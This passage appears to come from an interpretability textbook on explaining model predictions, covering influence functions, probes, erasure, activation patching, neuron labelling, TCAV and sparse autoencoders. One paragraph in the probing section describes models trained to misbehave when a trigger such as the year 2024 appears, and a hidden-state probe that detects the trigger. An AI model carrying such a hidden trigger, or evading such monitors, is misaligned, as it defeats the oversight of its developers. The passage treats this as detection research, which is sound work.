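In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) tested whether the estimates were still useful for BERT. They froze the first eight of its twelve layers and fine-tuned the rest on 10,000 examples, once for film-review sentiment and once for natural language inference. For each test example, they removed a tenth of the training data, retrained, and measured the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

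| Training examples removed | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive 10% | −6.00% | −11.62% |
| Most opposed 10% | +0.17% | +2.01% |
| 10% with influence nearest zero | −1.30% | +1.01% |
| Random 10% | −1.67% | +0.13% |

Removing the most supportive examples lowered confidence far more than removing random ones, so the ranking was informative. The result applies to groups of 1,000 examples and doesn't show that the single top-ranked example mattered. The estimates for the opposed examples were less useful, especially for sentiment.

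Han and colleagues then looked for a shortcut based on word overlap between sentences rather than on a single word. They used HANS, a set of inference problems designed to expose shortcuts, in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. One problem pairs "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" with "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly predicted that the second sentence follows from the first. It could have done so by interpreting the passive correctly, or by predicting "follows" whenever two sentences share most of their words.

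A heatmap can't distinguish these explanations, because word overlap isn't a property of any single token. The influential training examples suggested that overlap mattered. They had nothing to do with managers or secretaries, but in nearly all of them the two sentences shared many words. One supporting example paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". The strongest opposing examples, in which the second sentence did not follow from the first, also had high overlap.

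Han and colleagues measured this pattern by plotting each training example's overlap against its influence and fitting a quadratic curve. The curve bends upwards if overlap is high both among the examples that most strongly support the model's answer and among those that most strongly oppose it. The quadratic coefficient averaged about 0.0033 on HANS, whichever answer the model gave, and 0.00065 on 50 ordinary examples. Adding "not" to the second sentence cut the overlap coefficient from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while the coefficient for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027.

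This method can test for any property that a program can measure in the training examples, such as sentence length or word order, but someone has to think of the property first. Han and colleagues warn that finding a pattern in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model relies on it. Examples with high overlap may share something else that matters.

Editing the input can test whether the model relies on word overlap. Changing the second sentence to "The manager encouraged the secretary" keeps every word but reverses the roles, so it no longer follows from the first. If the model still answers "follows", it has missed the change in meaning, as expected of a model that relies on overlap. Rewriting the original second sentence in different words with the same meaning would test whether the model still answers "follows" when fewer words overlap.

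### Larger models and tests by retraining

Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes to score 10,000 training examples for one prediction. For large models, the main obstacle is the Hessian. The part of it for a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 280 trillion entries. The K-FAC approximation replaces this part with two smaller matrices totalling about 34 million entries. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used a refined version to extend influence functions to large language models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grosse and colleagues judged the results by reading the top-ranked texts and found that surface features often drove the scores.

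Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to create a stricter test. They removed every sentence their filters could find with a particular property, such as negative-polarity words like "anymore", and trained one GPT-2-type model with those sentences and one without. The largest model trained on the full data preferred correct sentences such as "I'm not playing anymore" to incorrect ones such as "I'm playing anymore" 86% of the time. When trained without the removed sentences, it did so 54% of the time, close to chance. The researchers kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highest.

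The share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the relevant property varied widely. At best, it was 86% for rules about phrases such as "there are few cars", 51% for negative-polarity words and for a rule about word order in questions, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital, the best share was 35% with one training corpus and 26% with the other. A standard keyword search found the reflexives perfectly, but it did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the four grammatical rules.

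These rankings compared a correct sentence with an incorrect one. For reflexives and negative-polarity words, ranking by the correct sentence alone wasn't enough, so someone explaining an ordinary prediction, with no incorrect sentence to compare, would get worse results.

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the test sentence. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But the filtered models had trained on such sentences and still failed, so these sentences alone can't explain the behaviour, though they may have helped in combination with the removed ones. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't test this by retraining without the top-ranked sentences, and they used only one random seed.

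Their models were trained from scratch, and the evidence they cite on fine-tuned models is mixed. In 2022, Akyurek and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual T5 on facts it didn't already know. Keyword search was better than TracIn at finding the training sentences that stated those facts. In 2026, Quirke and colleagues found that K-FAC's estimates matched the effect of leaving out examples better than those of TrackStar, which uses a substitute for the Hessian that takes less compute. But Jaburi and colleagues found in 2025 that a refined K-FAC often did no better than ignoring the Hessian.

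Retraining is an uncertain standard for measuring the influence of a single example, because the effect of removing it can depend heavily on the random seed, though averaging over many runs helps. Datamodels, a 2022 method that Barez and colleagues describe, trains many models on random subsets of the data and fits a linear formula that predicts an output from which examples were present. LIME does the same with words, but Datamodels requires a new training run for every sample. A 2023 method called TRAK approximates the result with only a few trained models.

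### Fine-tuning data and pretraining data

A fine-tuned model has learned from two datasets, but Han and colleagues scored only the fine-tuning examples. Such a ranking always has a top example, even when the prediction depends mostly on what the model learned in pretraining. BERT may already have learned from web text and books that "3 out of 10" goes with complaints, so that fine-tuning only had to connect complaints to the label "negative". The top-ranked reviews would then show how the model learned to assign the label, but not how it learned what the rating meant.

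Pretraining texts are hard to add to the ranking because developers often don't publish them and there may be billions. The influence formula is also derived for final weights that minimise a loss that includes the example being ranked. The fine-tuning loss doesn't include the pretraining texts, so the formula doesn't directly apply to them. TracIn could in principle use checkpoints from both stages, but developers rarely release the pretraining ones.

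Retraining can show whether the model needed rated reviews in its fine-tuning data to learn the shortcut. A developer can remove every review that contains a rating, fine-tune the same pretrained model on the rest, and change "3" to "8" in the test review. If the label still flips, the model didn't need the rated reviews, and removing them won't remove the shortcut. If the label no longer flips, the rated reviews were necessary, although pretraining may have been too. Running several seeds and a control that removes the same number of unrated reviews would show whether the change came from removing the ratings or from having less data.

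## What do probes show about a fine-tuned model's knowledge?

Retraining can show whether a classifier needed rated reviews to learn its shortcut, but not what the finished model's hidden states contain. Researchers study those states by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a review's rating is low, from the hidden states alone. If the probe works on new reviews, the states contain this information, but the model may not use it.

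### Training a linear probe

Suppose developers want to know whether a fine-tuned BERT carries the written rating to the start token, whose final hidden state determines the label. They run several thousand rated reviews through the classifier, keep its weights frozen, and save the start token's hidden state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$. They mark each state "low" or "high" according to the rating and set some reviews aside for testing. On the rest, they train a logistic regression:

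$$p(\text{low} \mid h_\ell) = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, a total of 769 numbers for the smaller BERT, and the developers repeat the training for every layer. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and moving a state along it raises the probe's score for "low".

The meaning of a probe's success depends on which token it reads. A probe on the token "3" should succeed even before the first layer, because the embedding already identifies the token. Success at the start token is more informative, because attention must have moved information about the rating there.

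Someone also has to name the property and label examples of it. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, search hidden states for features without labels.

### Probing relations between words

A probe can also test for grammatical relations between words. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probes for this. An edge probe takes the hidden states of one or two stretches of text, such as "cast" and "looks", and combines the states within each stretch into one vector. A small two-layer network then uses the result to predict a label such as "subject of the verb". The probe receives no other part of the sentence, so any information it uses from the wider context must already be in those hidden states.

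Tenney and colleagues applied the same design to pretrained models without fine-tuning them. They tested eight kinds of task, from parts of speech to coreference (whether "Disney" and "it" refer to the same thing). Probes on the models' hidden states did much better on syntax than probes on word vectors that ignore context, but only modestly better on meaning. The larger BERT beat ELMo, an older recurrent language model, by 2.7 points of F1 on average and by 7.4 on one coreference test.

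An edge probe needs someone to supply the pairs of words. The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning proposed in 2019, instead tries to recover a whole syntax tree. In "The cast looks bored", "The" attaches to "cast", while "cast" and "bored" both attach to "looks". The distance between two words is the number of steps between them in this tree, so "The" is one step from "cast" and three from "bored". The probe learns a matrix $B$ that makes squared distances between transformed hidden states match these steps. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) gives the training objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

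$$\min_B \sum_s \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Bigl|\, d_T(i,j) - \lVert Bh_i - Bh_j \rVert^2 \Bigr|$$

Here $|s|$ is the length of sentence $s$ and $d_T(i,j)$ is the distance between words $i$ and $j$ in its tree.

The distance is squared because ordinary straight-line distances can't exactly match a tree that branches. Suppose three words attach to a fourth. Each is one step from the fourth and two steps from the other two. With ordinary distances, the fourth word would have to lie at the midpoint of every pair, which is impossible for three separate points. Squared distances can match any tree exactly if each link is a step of length 1 in a direction perpendicular to all the other links. The four words of our sentence could be placed at (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), where the squared distance from "The" to "bored" is 3.

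Researchers recover a tree by linking all the words without loops so that the total distance is as small as possible. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that the order of the distances is enough to determine the tree. The usual score is the share of correct links recovered, according to *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026). These links have no direction or grammatical label. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later version, the Polar Probe, that adds both.

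### What a high score licenses

High probe accuracy shows only that this class of probe can decode the property from these hidden states on data like this. Low accuracy is even less conclusive, because the property may be absent, or the probe may be too simple or trained on too few examples to find it.

Even the narrow conclusion requires comparing the probe's accuracy with baselines, the easiest of which is always guessing the most common label. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) predicted named-entity labels from BERT's hidden states with 93.5% accuracy, but this baseline would have scored 86.1%.

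A classifier trained on the text without the model shows how accurately the words alone predict the label. Comparing the probe with one trained on a network with random weights shows how much of its accuracy depends on pretraining. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports the second comparison for part-of-speech tagging. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. Most of the accuracy on ELMo therefore didn't depend on what the layers above the word vectors had learned.

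Hewitt and Liang suspected that probes were memorising words. A probe that can identify "cast" from a hidden state can learn that "cast" is usually a noun. To measure this, they created a control task in which each word in the vocabulary has the same randomly chosen tag in every sentence. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to memorise them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

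| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the network from 1,000 hidden units to 10 barely lowered its score on the real task. Dropout, the most common way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably help.

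Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's second layer scored 96.6% on parts of speech, slightly lower than the first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4). Probes on the first layer may have scored higher because that layer makes words easier to identify, not because it represents grammar better.

Two papers question the control task. A word's real tag depends on context, since "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control tag never changes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best solution to the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor imitation of the linguistic task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.5% on the control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the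 opposite. Success on the control task's random tags may partly reflect information in the representation, such as the identity of each word.

A control works best when it targets the cue that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help when copied into another run. Early states helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. To rule this out, the control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat their controls. The average margin was 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

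### Simple or powerful probes?

The argument for simple probes is that a powerful probe can learn the task itself. If the hidden states preserve the whole text, a large enough probe with enough examples could learn to predict the rating from them, much as a new classifier would. Hewitt and Liang also saw signs of this in their probes' errors. Their one-layer network often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, perhaps because it combined separate cues for plurals and names. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

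The case for powerful probes starts from the amount of information in the states. For a property $Z$, such as the rating, information theory gives

$$I(h; Z) \le I(\text{text}; Z)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing a text can lose information about the rating but cannot add any. A weak probe may miss some of what remains, so a more accurate probe gives a better estimate of $I(h; Z)$, however complex it is. Simple probes can also miss real structure. On predicting which word each word attaches to, the one-layer network scored 92.3% and the simpler bilinear probe 89.0%. But the network scored 93.0% on the matching control task, so even this gain is hard to interpret.

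Both arguments are sound, but they concern different quantities. A powerful probe estimates whether the information is still present, which it usually is if the model preserves most of its input. A simple probe tests whether the information is easy to extract, which matters more when the next step in the model is simple, such as the linear output layer of a classifier.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures ease of extraction directly, as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In one version, the sender transmits labels in batches, and both sides retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far. A label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits if the probe gave it probability $p$, so a label given 50% takes 1 bit and a label given 95% takes 0.07. Suppose the probe gives the right label a probability of 50% on each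 of the first 50 of 1,000 reviews, and 95% on the rest. The total is about 120 bits. If the probe needs 500 reviews to reach 95%, the total is about 537 bits, although the final accuracy is the same. Unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't require researchers to tune the probe's size first.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive the choice of probe from a symmetry. Two models can give the same outputs while using different coordinates for their hidden states. Lee and Kondor prove that, under mild conditions, the final hidden states of two such models differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A family of probes should then reproduce the same scores in either set of coordinates. The only families that do so with a limited number of parameters are polynomials up to some fixed degree, and linear probes are the degree 1 case.

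A degree-2, or quadratic, probe adds products of coordinates. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for a praising text and −1 for a critical one, and another does the same for high and low ratings. No weighted sum of the two can detect a rating that contradicts the text, but their product is −1 exactly when they disagree. In a synthetic test of this kind, Lee and Kondor's linear probe scored 50.1% and their quadratic probe 100%. Lee and Kondor also used probes on three Pythia language models to predict whether a subject and a verb agree in number. A linear combination of simpler probes' scores reached 0.73 to 0.76 on the same ranking scale as before, and a degree-2 combination reached 0.90 to 0.96.

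The proof doesn't settle the dispute over powerful probes. In the agreement test, the subjects and verbs came from different sentences, so the language model had never compared them. The probe computed agreement from two properties that the model had stored separately. A quadratic probe can therefore compute a relation that the model may not represent. The exact theorem also covers only the final layer, and Lee and Kondor expect that middle layers may follow other symmetries.

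### Probes on unfamiliar data

A random test split contains the same accidental patterns as the training data, so it can't show whether a probe found the intended property. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*. They trained probes on seven embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, to predict language learners' levels on a standard European scale. The learners' essays came from nine collections in seven languages. Their agreement score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance, and it penalises large errors more than small ones.

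| Predictor | Essays from familiar collections | Essays from a collection left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Three surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Difference | 0.141 | 0.043 |

The surface features were essay length, average sentence length and average word length. On an unfamiliar collection, the probes' agreement fell by 35% (the paper says 37.9%), and most of their lead over these features disappeared. Neither larger models nor more complex probes solved the problem.

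The uneven mix of levels across the collections may explain the fall. About 96% of the Italian essays were at two lower-middle levels, while about 76% of those in one English collection were at upper-middle level or above. A probe that detects the language or the essay topic can therefore narrow down the level without measuring the quality of the writing. The collections also used different rating methods, and one based the level on the course a learner was taking, so some of the fall may come from labels that aren't quite equivalent across collections.

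Other probes have transferred better. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the last token to separate 50,000 sentences from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probe then outperformed the language models' own sentence probabilities on three English benchmarks of grammatical judgement, even though the errors in those benchmarks are much subtler than the damage in its training data. It did worse than those probabilities at spotting implausible but grammatical sentences, which is expected if it detects grammar rather than plausibility.

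The English-trained probe also worked to some extent in other languages, which makes it unlikely that the probe had only learned to recognise the artificial damage. On Swedish sentences, it reached 0.83 on the ranking scale with a Gemma model, compared with 0.66 for sentence probability. On pairs of Dutch sentences that differed only slightly, sentence probability remained more accurate for all four models.

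*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) probed four instruction-tuned decoders just before they answered a request. The probes predicted whether the request needed outside information, whether it needed a calculation or other processing, and whether it would change anything in the world, such as by booking a flight. On ordinary requests, without misleading wording, the probes got all three right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. Classifiers that saw only the text reached 83.3% to 86.0%, so most of the probes' accuracy didn't require the decoders' hidden states.

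Choo and colleagues then wrote 220 deceptive requests. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" listed 44 cables, and the question was how many it listed. The title suggests a need for live data, but the answer is in the request. The probes' accuracy fell to 58–62%, and the text classifiers' to 36–39%. The hidden states therefore contain something about the requests beyond the word patterns these classifiers could use, though the probes were also often wrong.

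The decoders did much worse when Choo and colleagues asked them to classify the ordinary requests in words, getting 54% to 69% right. The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompts contained four examples. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use the decoded information to choose tools.

A probe can be useful for monitoring even if the model doesn't use the information it detects, because a monitor only has to recognise the model's state. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on models that developers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared, such as the year 2024. A detector based on a single direction in the hidden states separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly. Explaining a prediction would also require showing that the detected state affected the output.

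### A coordinate that does nothing

Suppose a classifier's last hidden state has two coordinates. The first, $h_1$, is +1 if the text is praising and −1 if it is critical. The second, $h_2$, is +1 if the written rating is high and −1 if it is low. The output layer computes the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative" as $2h_1 + 0h_2$.

| Reviews | Text, $h_1$ | Rating, $h_2$ | Logit difference |
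|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 10 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| 10 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| 40 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

A linear probe with weights (0, 1) predicts the rating with 100% accuracy. It would pass every test in the preceding sections, including those on new data and misleading texts. Yet changing $h_2$ never changes the model's output, because $h_2$ has zero weight in that output.

In a real network, we can't find the answer by looking at two weights, because many later layers may process a hidden state. Researchers therefore change the hidden state and observe the effect on the output.

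### Erasing a property

One approach is to remove the decoded information and let the model continue. For a probe with weights $w$, the simplest erasure removes the part of the hidden state that lies along $w$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

In the example, this sets $h_2$ to zero and correctly leaves every output unchanged. But a new probe on $h_1$ would still predict the rating with 80% accuracy, because text and rating agree in 80 of the 100 reviews.

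*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which removes such leftovers. The method trains a probe, removes the probe's direction, trains another on what remains, and continues until no linear probe does better than guessing. In the example, the second round removes $h_1$, and with it the sentiment of the text, because sentiment was correlated with the rating. Every logit difference is now zero, so the classifier appears to depend on the rating, which it never used.

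Repeated removal can also do unnecessary damage. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of removal with a single projection that makes the average vectors of two groups equal. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did, and it did less to disturb the relations between other words.

*LEACE* (2023) proves why averages are the right target. Linear predictors trained with the usual losses can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average hidden state. LEACE achieves this with the smallest possible change, using one formula instead of repeated training:

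$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mathbb{E}[h])$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the states so that every direction varies equally and none are correlated. $P$ then picks out the directions that vary with the property, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the original states removes all linear correlation with the property.

In the example, the formula sets $h_2$ to zero and replaces $h_1$ with $h_1 - 0.6h_2$, where 0.6 is the correlation between text and rating. In reviews whose text and rating agree, $h_1$ moves from ±1 to ±0.4, and in the others it moves to ±1.6. The average of $h_1$ is now zero for both high and low ratings. No predicted label changes, but the classifier's confidence falls from 88% to 69% when text and rating agree and rises to 96% when they don't. This is a smaller change than setting both coordinates to zero would cause. It still alters the output of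 a model that ignored the rating, because the erasure cancels the correlation by making $h_1$ depend on the rating.

The guarantee also doesn't cover every linear rule. After the erasure, guessing "high rating" whenever $h_1$ is above zero would still be right for 80 of the 100 reviews. Ordinary probe training doesn't find this rule because the ten large errors on each side cancel the many small successes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that equal averages don't stop every linear score from ranking examples better than chance. It also describes SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the correlation between the hidden states and the task's label. If several layers follow the erasure, the model could also use any nonlinear traces that remain.

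### What BERT loses

Elazar and colleagues combined erasure with a test of the model's behaviour, a method they call amnesic probing. They used iterative projection on BERT's last hidden states and measured how well BERT still predicted the word at each position. Accuracy before erasure was about 94% because the words were visible in the input. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

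| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
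| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries resemble $h_2$ in the two-coordinate example. A probe predicted them with accuracy well above the 59% achievable by always guessing the same label, but removing them did not reduce the model's accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property affected the model.

The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is stronger, since random removal did much less damage. When the target words were hidden, the errors were also consistent with the loss of part-of-speech information. Removing the 12 tags reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "final" instead of "a".

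The result for grammatical relations is weak. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions left only 30, and random removal was nearly as harmful. Elazar and colleagues also tested whether erasing a property removed other information, by giving the model the property's true labels and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 tags but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing those relations had removed other information too. Comparing against random removal can't reveal this problem, because random directions are no more likely to remove information correlated with the erased property than any other information.

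If erasing a property has no effect, the model may still have used it in an earlier layer or may have another copy of it. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the test at each layer. When the target words were hidden, erasing information about phrase boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers.

### Copying a state between runs

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run instead of deleting it. To test where the model represents the rating, one can run it on a review with a "3" and on the same review with an "8", then copy a hidden state from the second run into the first and let the model finish. If the label changes, the copied state carries information about the rating that can affect the output. Eshuijs and colleagues used this method to trace the effect of the planted actors' names.

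Patching has an advantage over erasure here because the copied values come from a real input. In the two-coordinate example, the two versions of a critical review have the states (−1, −1) and (−1, +1). Copying the whole state changes only $h_2$, so the output stays the same, which is the correct result.

Researchers can also copy only the part of the state along a probe's direction, which Barez and colleagues describe as a way to test the probe. This is more specific, but it depends on the probe having found the right direction. Suppose the rating coordinate were noisy, so the probe also relied on the text and learned the direction (0.6, 0.8). Using the same two states, copying this part from the second to the first moves the first from (−1, −1) to (−0.04, 0.28). The probability of "positive" rises from 12% to 48%, although the output layer still doesn't use the rating. Because the probe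 learned the correlation between text and rating, the intervention also changes the text coordinate, which makes the rating appear to affect the output.

### Following one review through the layers

Probes are global tools, but they can also describe a single prediction. Developers can train a probe for low ratings at every layer and then apply all of them to our review. Suppose these probes' scores at the start token stay near 50% through layer 5, jump to 90% at layer 6 and stay there. Suppose also that the scores from a second set of probes, for negative sentiment, start to rise at layer 8. The natural interpretation is that the model collected the rating first and then used it to choose the label.

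The same scores have other possible explanations. The layer-6 probe may be responding to "bored" and "goes nowhere", which tend to accompany low ratings. Or the model may encode the rating at layer 6 but never use it, as with $h_2$, and predict the sentiment from the words instead. The probes are also trained separately for each layer, so a jump in score from one layer to the next may partly reflect a better probe.

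Developers can test the first alternative by running the same probes on the review with "8" in place of "3". If the score for a low rating stays at 90%, the probe was responding to the rest of the text. If the score drops, developers can copy the start token's state at layer 6 from the "8" run into the original run. If the predicted label then changes, this would show that an effect of the rating had reached the start token by layer 6 and could decide the prediction. If the label doesn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the tokens "3", "out" and "10" still carry the low rating, and attention in later layers could copy it to the start token again.

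BERT can restore lost information in this way. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of the first seven layers, with all words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Erasing them from a later layer lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. The layers where a property is easiest to read can also differ from those where it matters most. With the target words hidden, parts of speech were easy to read only towards the last layers, yet erasing them did some of the most harm around layer 3.

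## Can neurons, learned features or concepts summarise what a model knows?

A probe finds only properties that someone has labelled. For a broader summary, researchers can describe what each neuron responds to, or train a second network that splits the hidden states into more readable features. Concept testing still needs a person to choose the concept, but it measures how the concept affects the predicted label, which a probe doesn't do.

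### Ranking and labelling neurons

A neuron usually means one of the intermediate values an MLP computes, though some researchers use the word for one coordinate of a hidden state. According to Barez and colleagues, early researchers inspected neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. In 2019, Dalvi and colleagues automated the search by training a probe for a property and using the probe's weights to find the relevant neurons.

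Ranking neurons by a probe's weights can be misleading. If two neurons always have the same activation, a probe that gives them weights 1 and 0 makes the same predictions as one that gives them weights 0 and 1, so either neuron could rank first even though both carry the same information.

Researchers label a neuron by looking for what the texts that activate it most have in common. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to The Decoder, GPT-4 first saw pieces of text with a neuron's activations and wrote a label. InfoQ (2023) gives the example of a neuron that responds to phrases related to community. GPT-4 then used the label to simulate the neuron's activations, and the label's score measured how closely the simulated activations matched the real ones.

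Suppose a neuron is active only at "3" and "10" in our review. Given the label "numbers in ratings", GPT-4 would predict high activations at those two tokens, so the label would score well. Given "complaints about films", it would predict activity at "bored" and "nowhere", so that label would score badly. But the label "any number" would score just as well on this review as "numbers in ratings". Only a text with another kind of number, such as a date, could show which of these two labels fits better.

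Most labels scored poorly. OpenAI reported scores of at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, and most of these neurons were not very interesting. More capable models wrote better labels, so current models would probably do better than GPT-4. However, a label that describes what activates a neuron doesn't explain what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops, and says it could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or helping to count sentences.

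### One neuron, several meanings

A label can also depend on which texts the researchers inspect. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through a pretrained BERT without fine-tuning it. They treated each of the 768 coordinates of the start token's final hidden state as a neuron. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, it was most active on sentences that began with a date and described events, and in novels, on sentences about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

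Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. Across four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Random directions, which mix all 768 coordinates arbitrarily, produced patterns 82% of the time. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a natural unit of the model.

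Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this "interpretability illusion" mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar hidden states, so the ten furthest along any direction often share a topic. Each dataset's hidden states also occupy their own region, so the shared topic changes with the dataset. Some annotators were also much more likely than others to see a pattern.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single dataset. For 1.6% of pairs, the word's frequency rose in all four datasets or fell in all four, far more than chance would produce.

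A label that holds only on film reviews may be good enough for a fine-tuned classifier that will read only film reviews. The label becomes a problem when someone uses it to predict how the classifier will treat restaurant reviews or news.

### Testing a chosen concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start from a concept instead of a neuron. They developed their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), on image classifiers, but it works on any hidden state. To test the concept "high rating", developers collect texts with high ratings and a set of random texts, then train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept vector $v$. The sensitivity of label $k$ to the concept on input $x$ is

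$$S(x) = \nabla_h\, \text{logit}_k(h(x)) \cdot v$$

where $h(x)$ is the hidden state. A positive value means that a small step along $v$ raises the label's logit. The TCAV score is the share of inputs in class $k$ with a positive sensitivity. A score of 0.9 for "high rating" and the label "positive" means that the step raises the logit for 90% of positive reviews, not that ratings account for 90% of the predictions.

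Even a meaningless set of examples produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrain the probe, typically 500 times with different random examples, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

This test doesn't protect against correlated concepts. In the earlier classifier, $h_1$ represents praise, $h_2$ represents the rating, and the logit difference is $2h_1$. High ratings usually accompany praise, so the concept vector for high ratings might be (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity of the logit difference is then 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2 for every review, so the TCAV score is 1 even though the classifier ignores ratings. Retraining against new random texts would not help, because the correlation is in the concept examples. If both sets contained the same reviews with only the rating changed, the vector would be (0, 1) and the sensitivity would be 0.

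The TCAV score also doesn't depend on the size of the sensitivities, so a sensitivity of 0.001 on every review would give a score of 1 too. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that averages the sensitivities. This accounts for their size but lets positive and negative values cancel.

### Learning features with a sparse autoencoder

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, with some overlap between them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions without labels. It is a small network that encodes a hidden state $h$ as a long list of feature activations $z$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the hidden state from them:

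$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps activations from being negative. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the general form of the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

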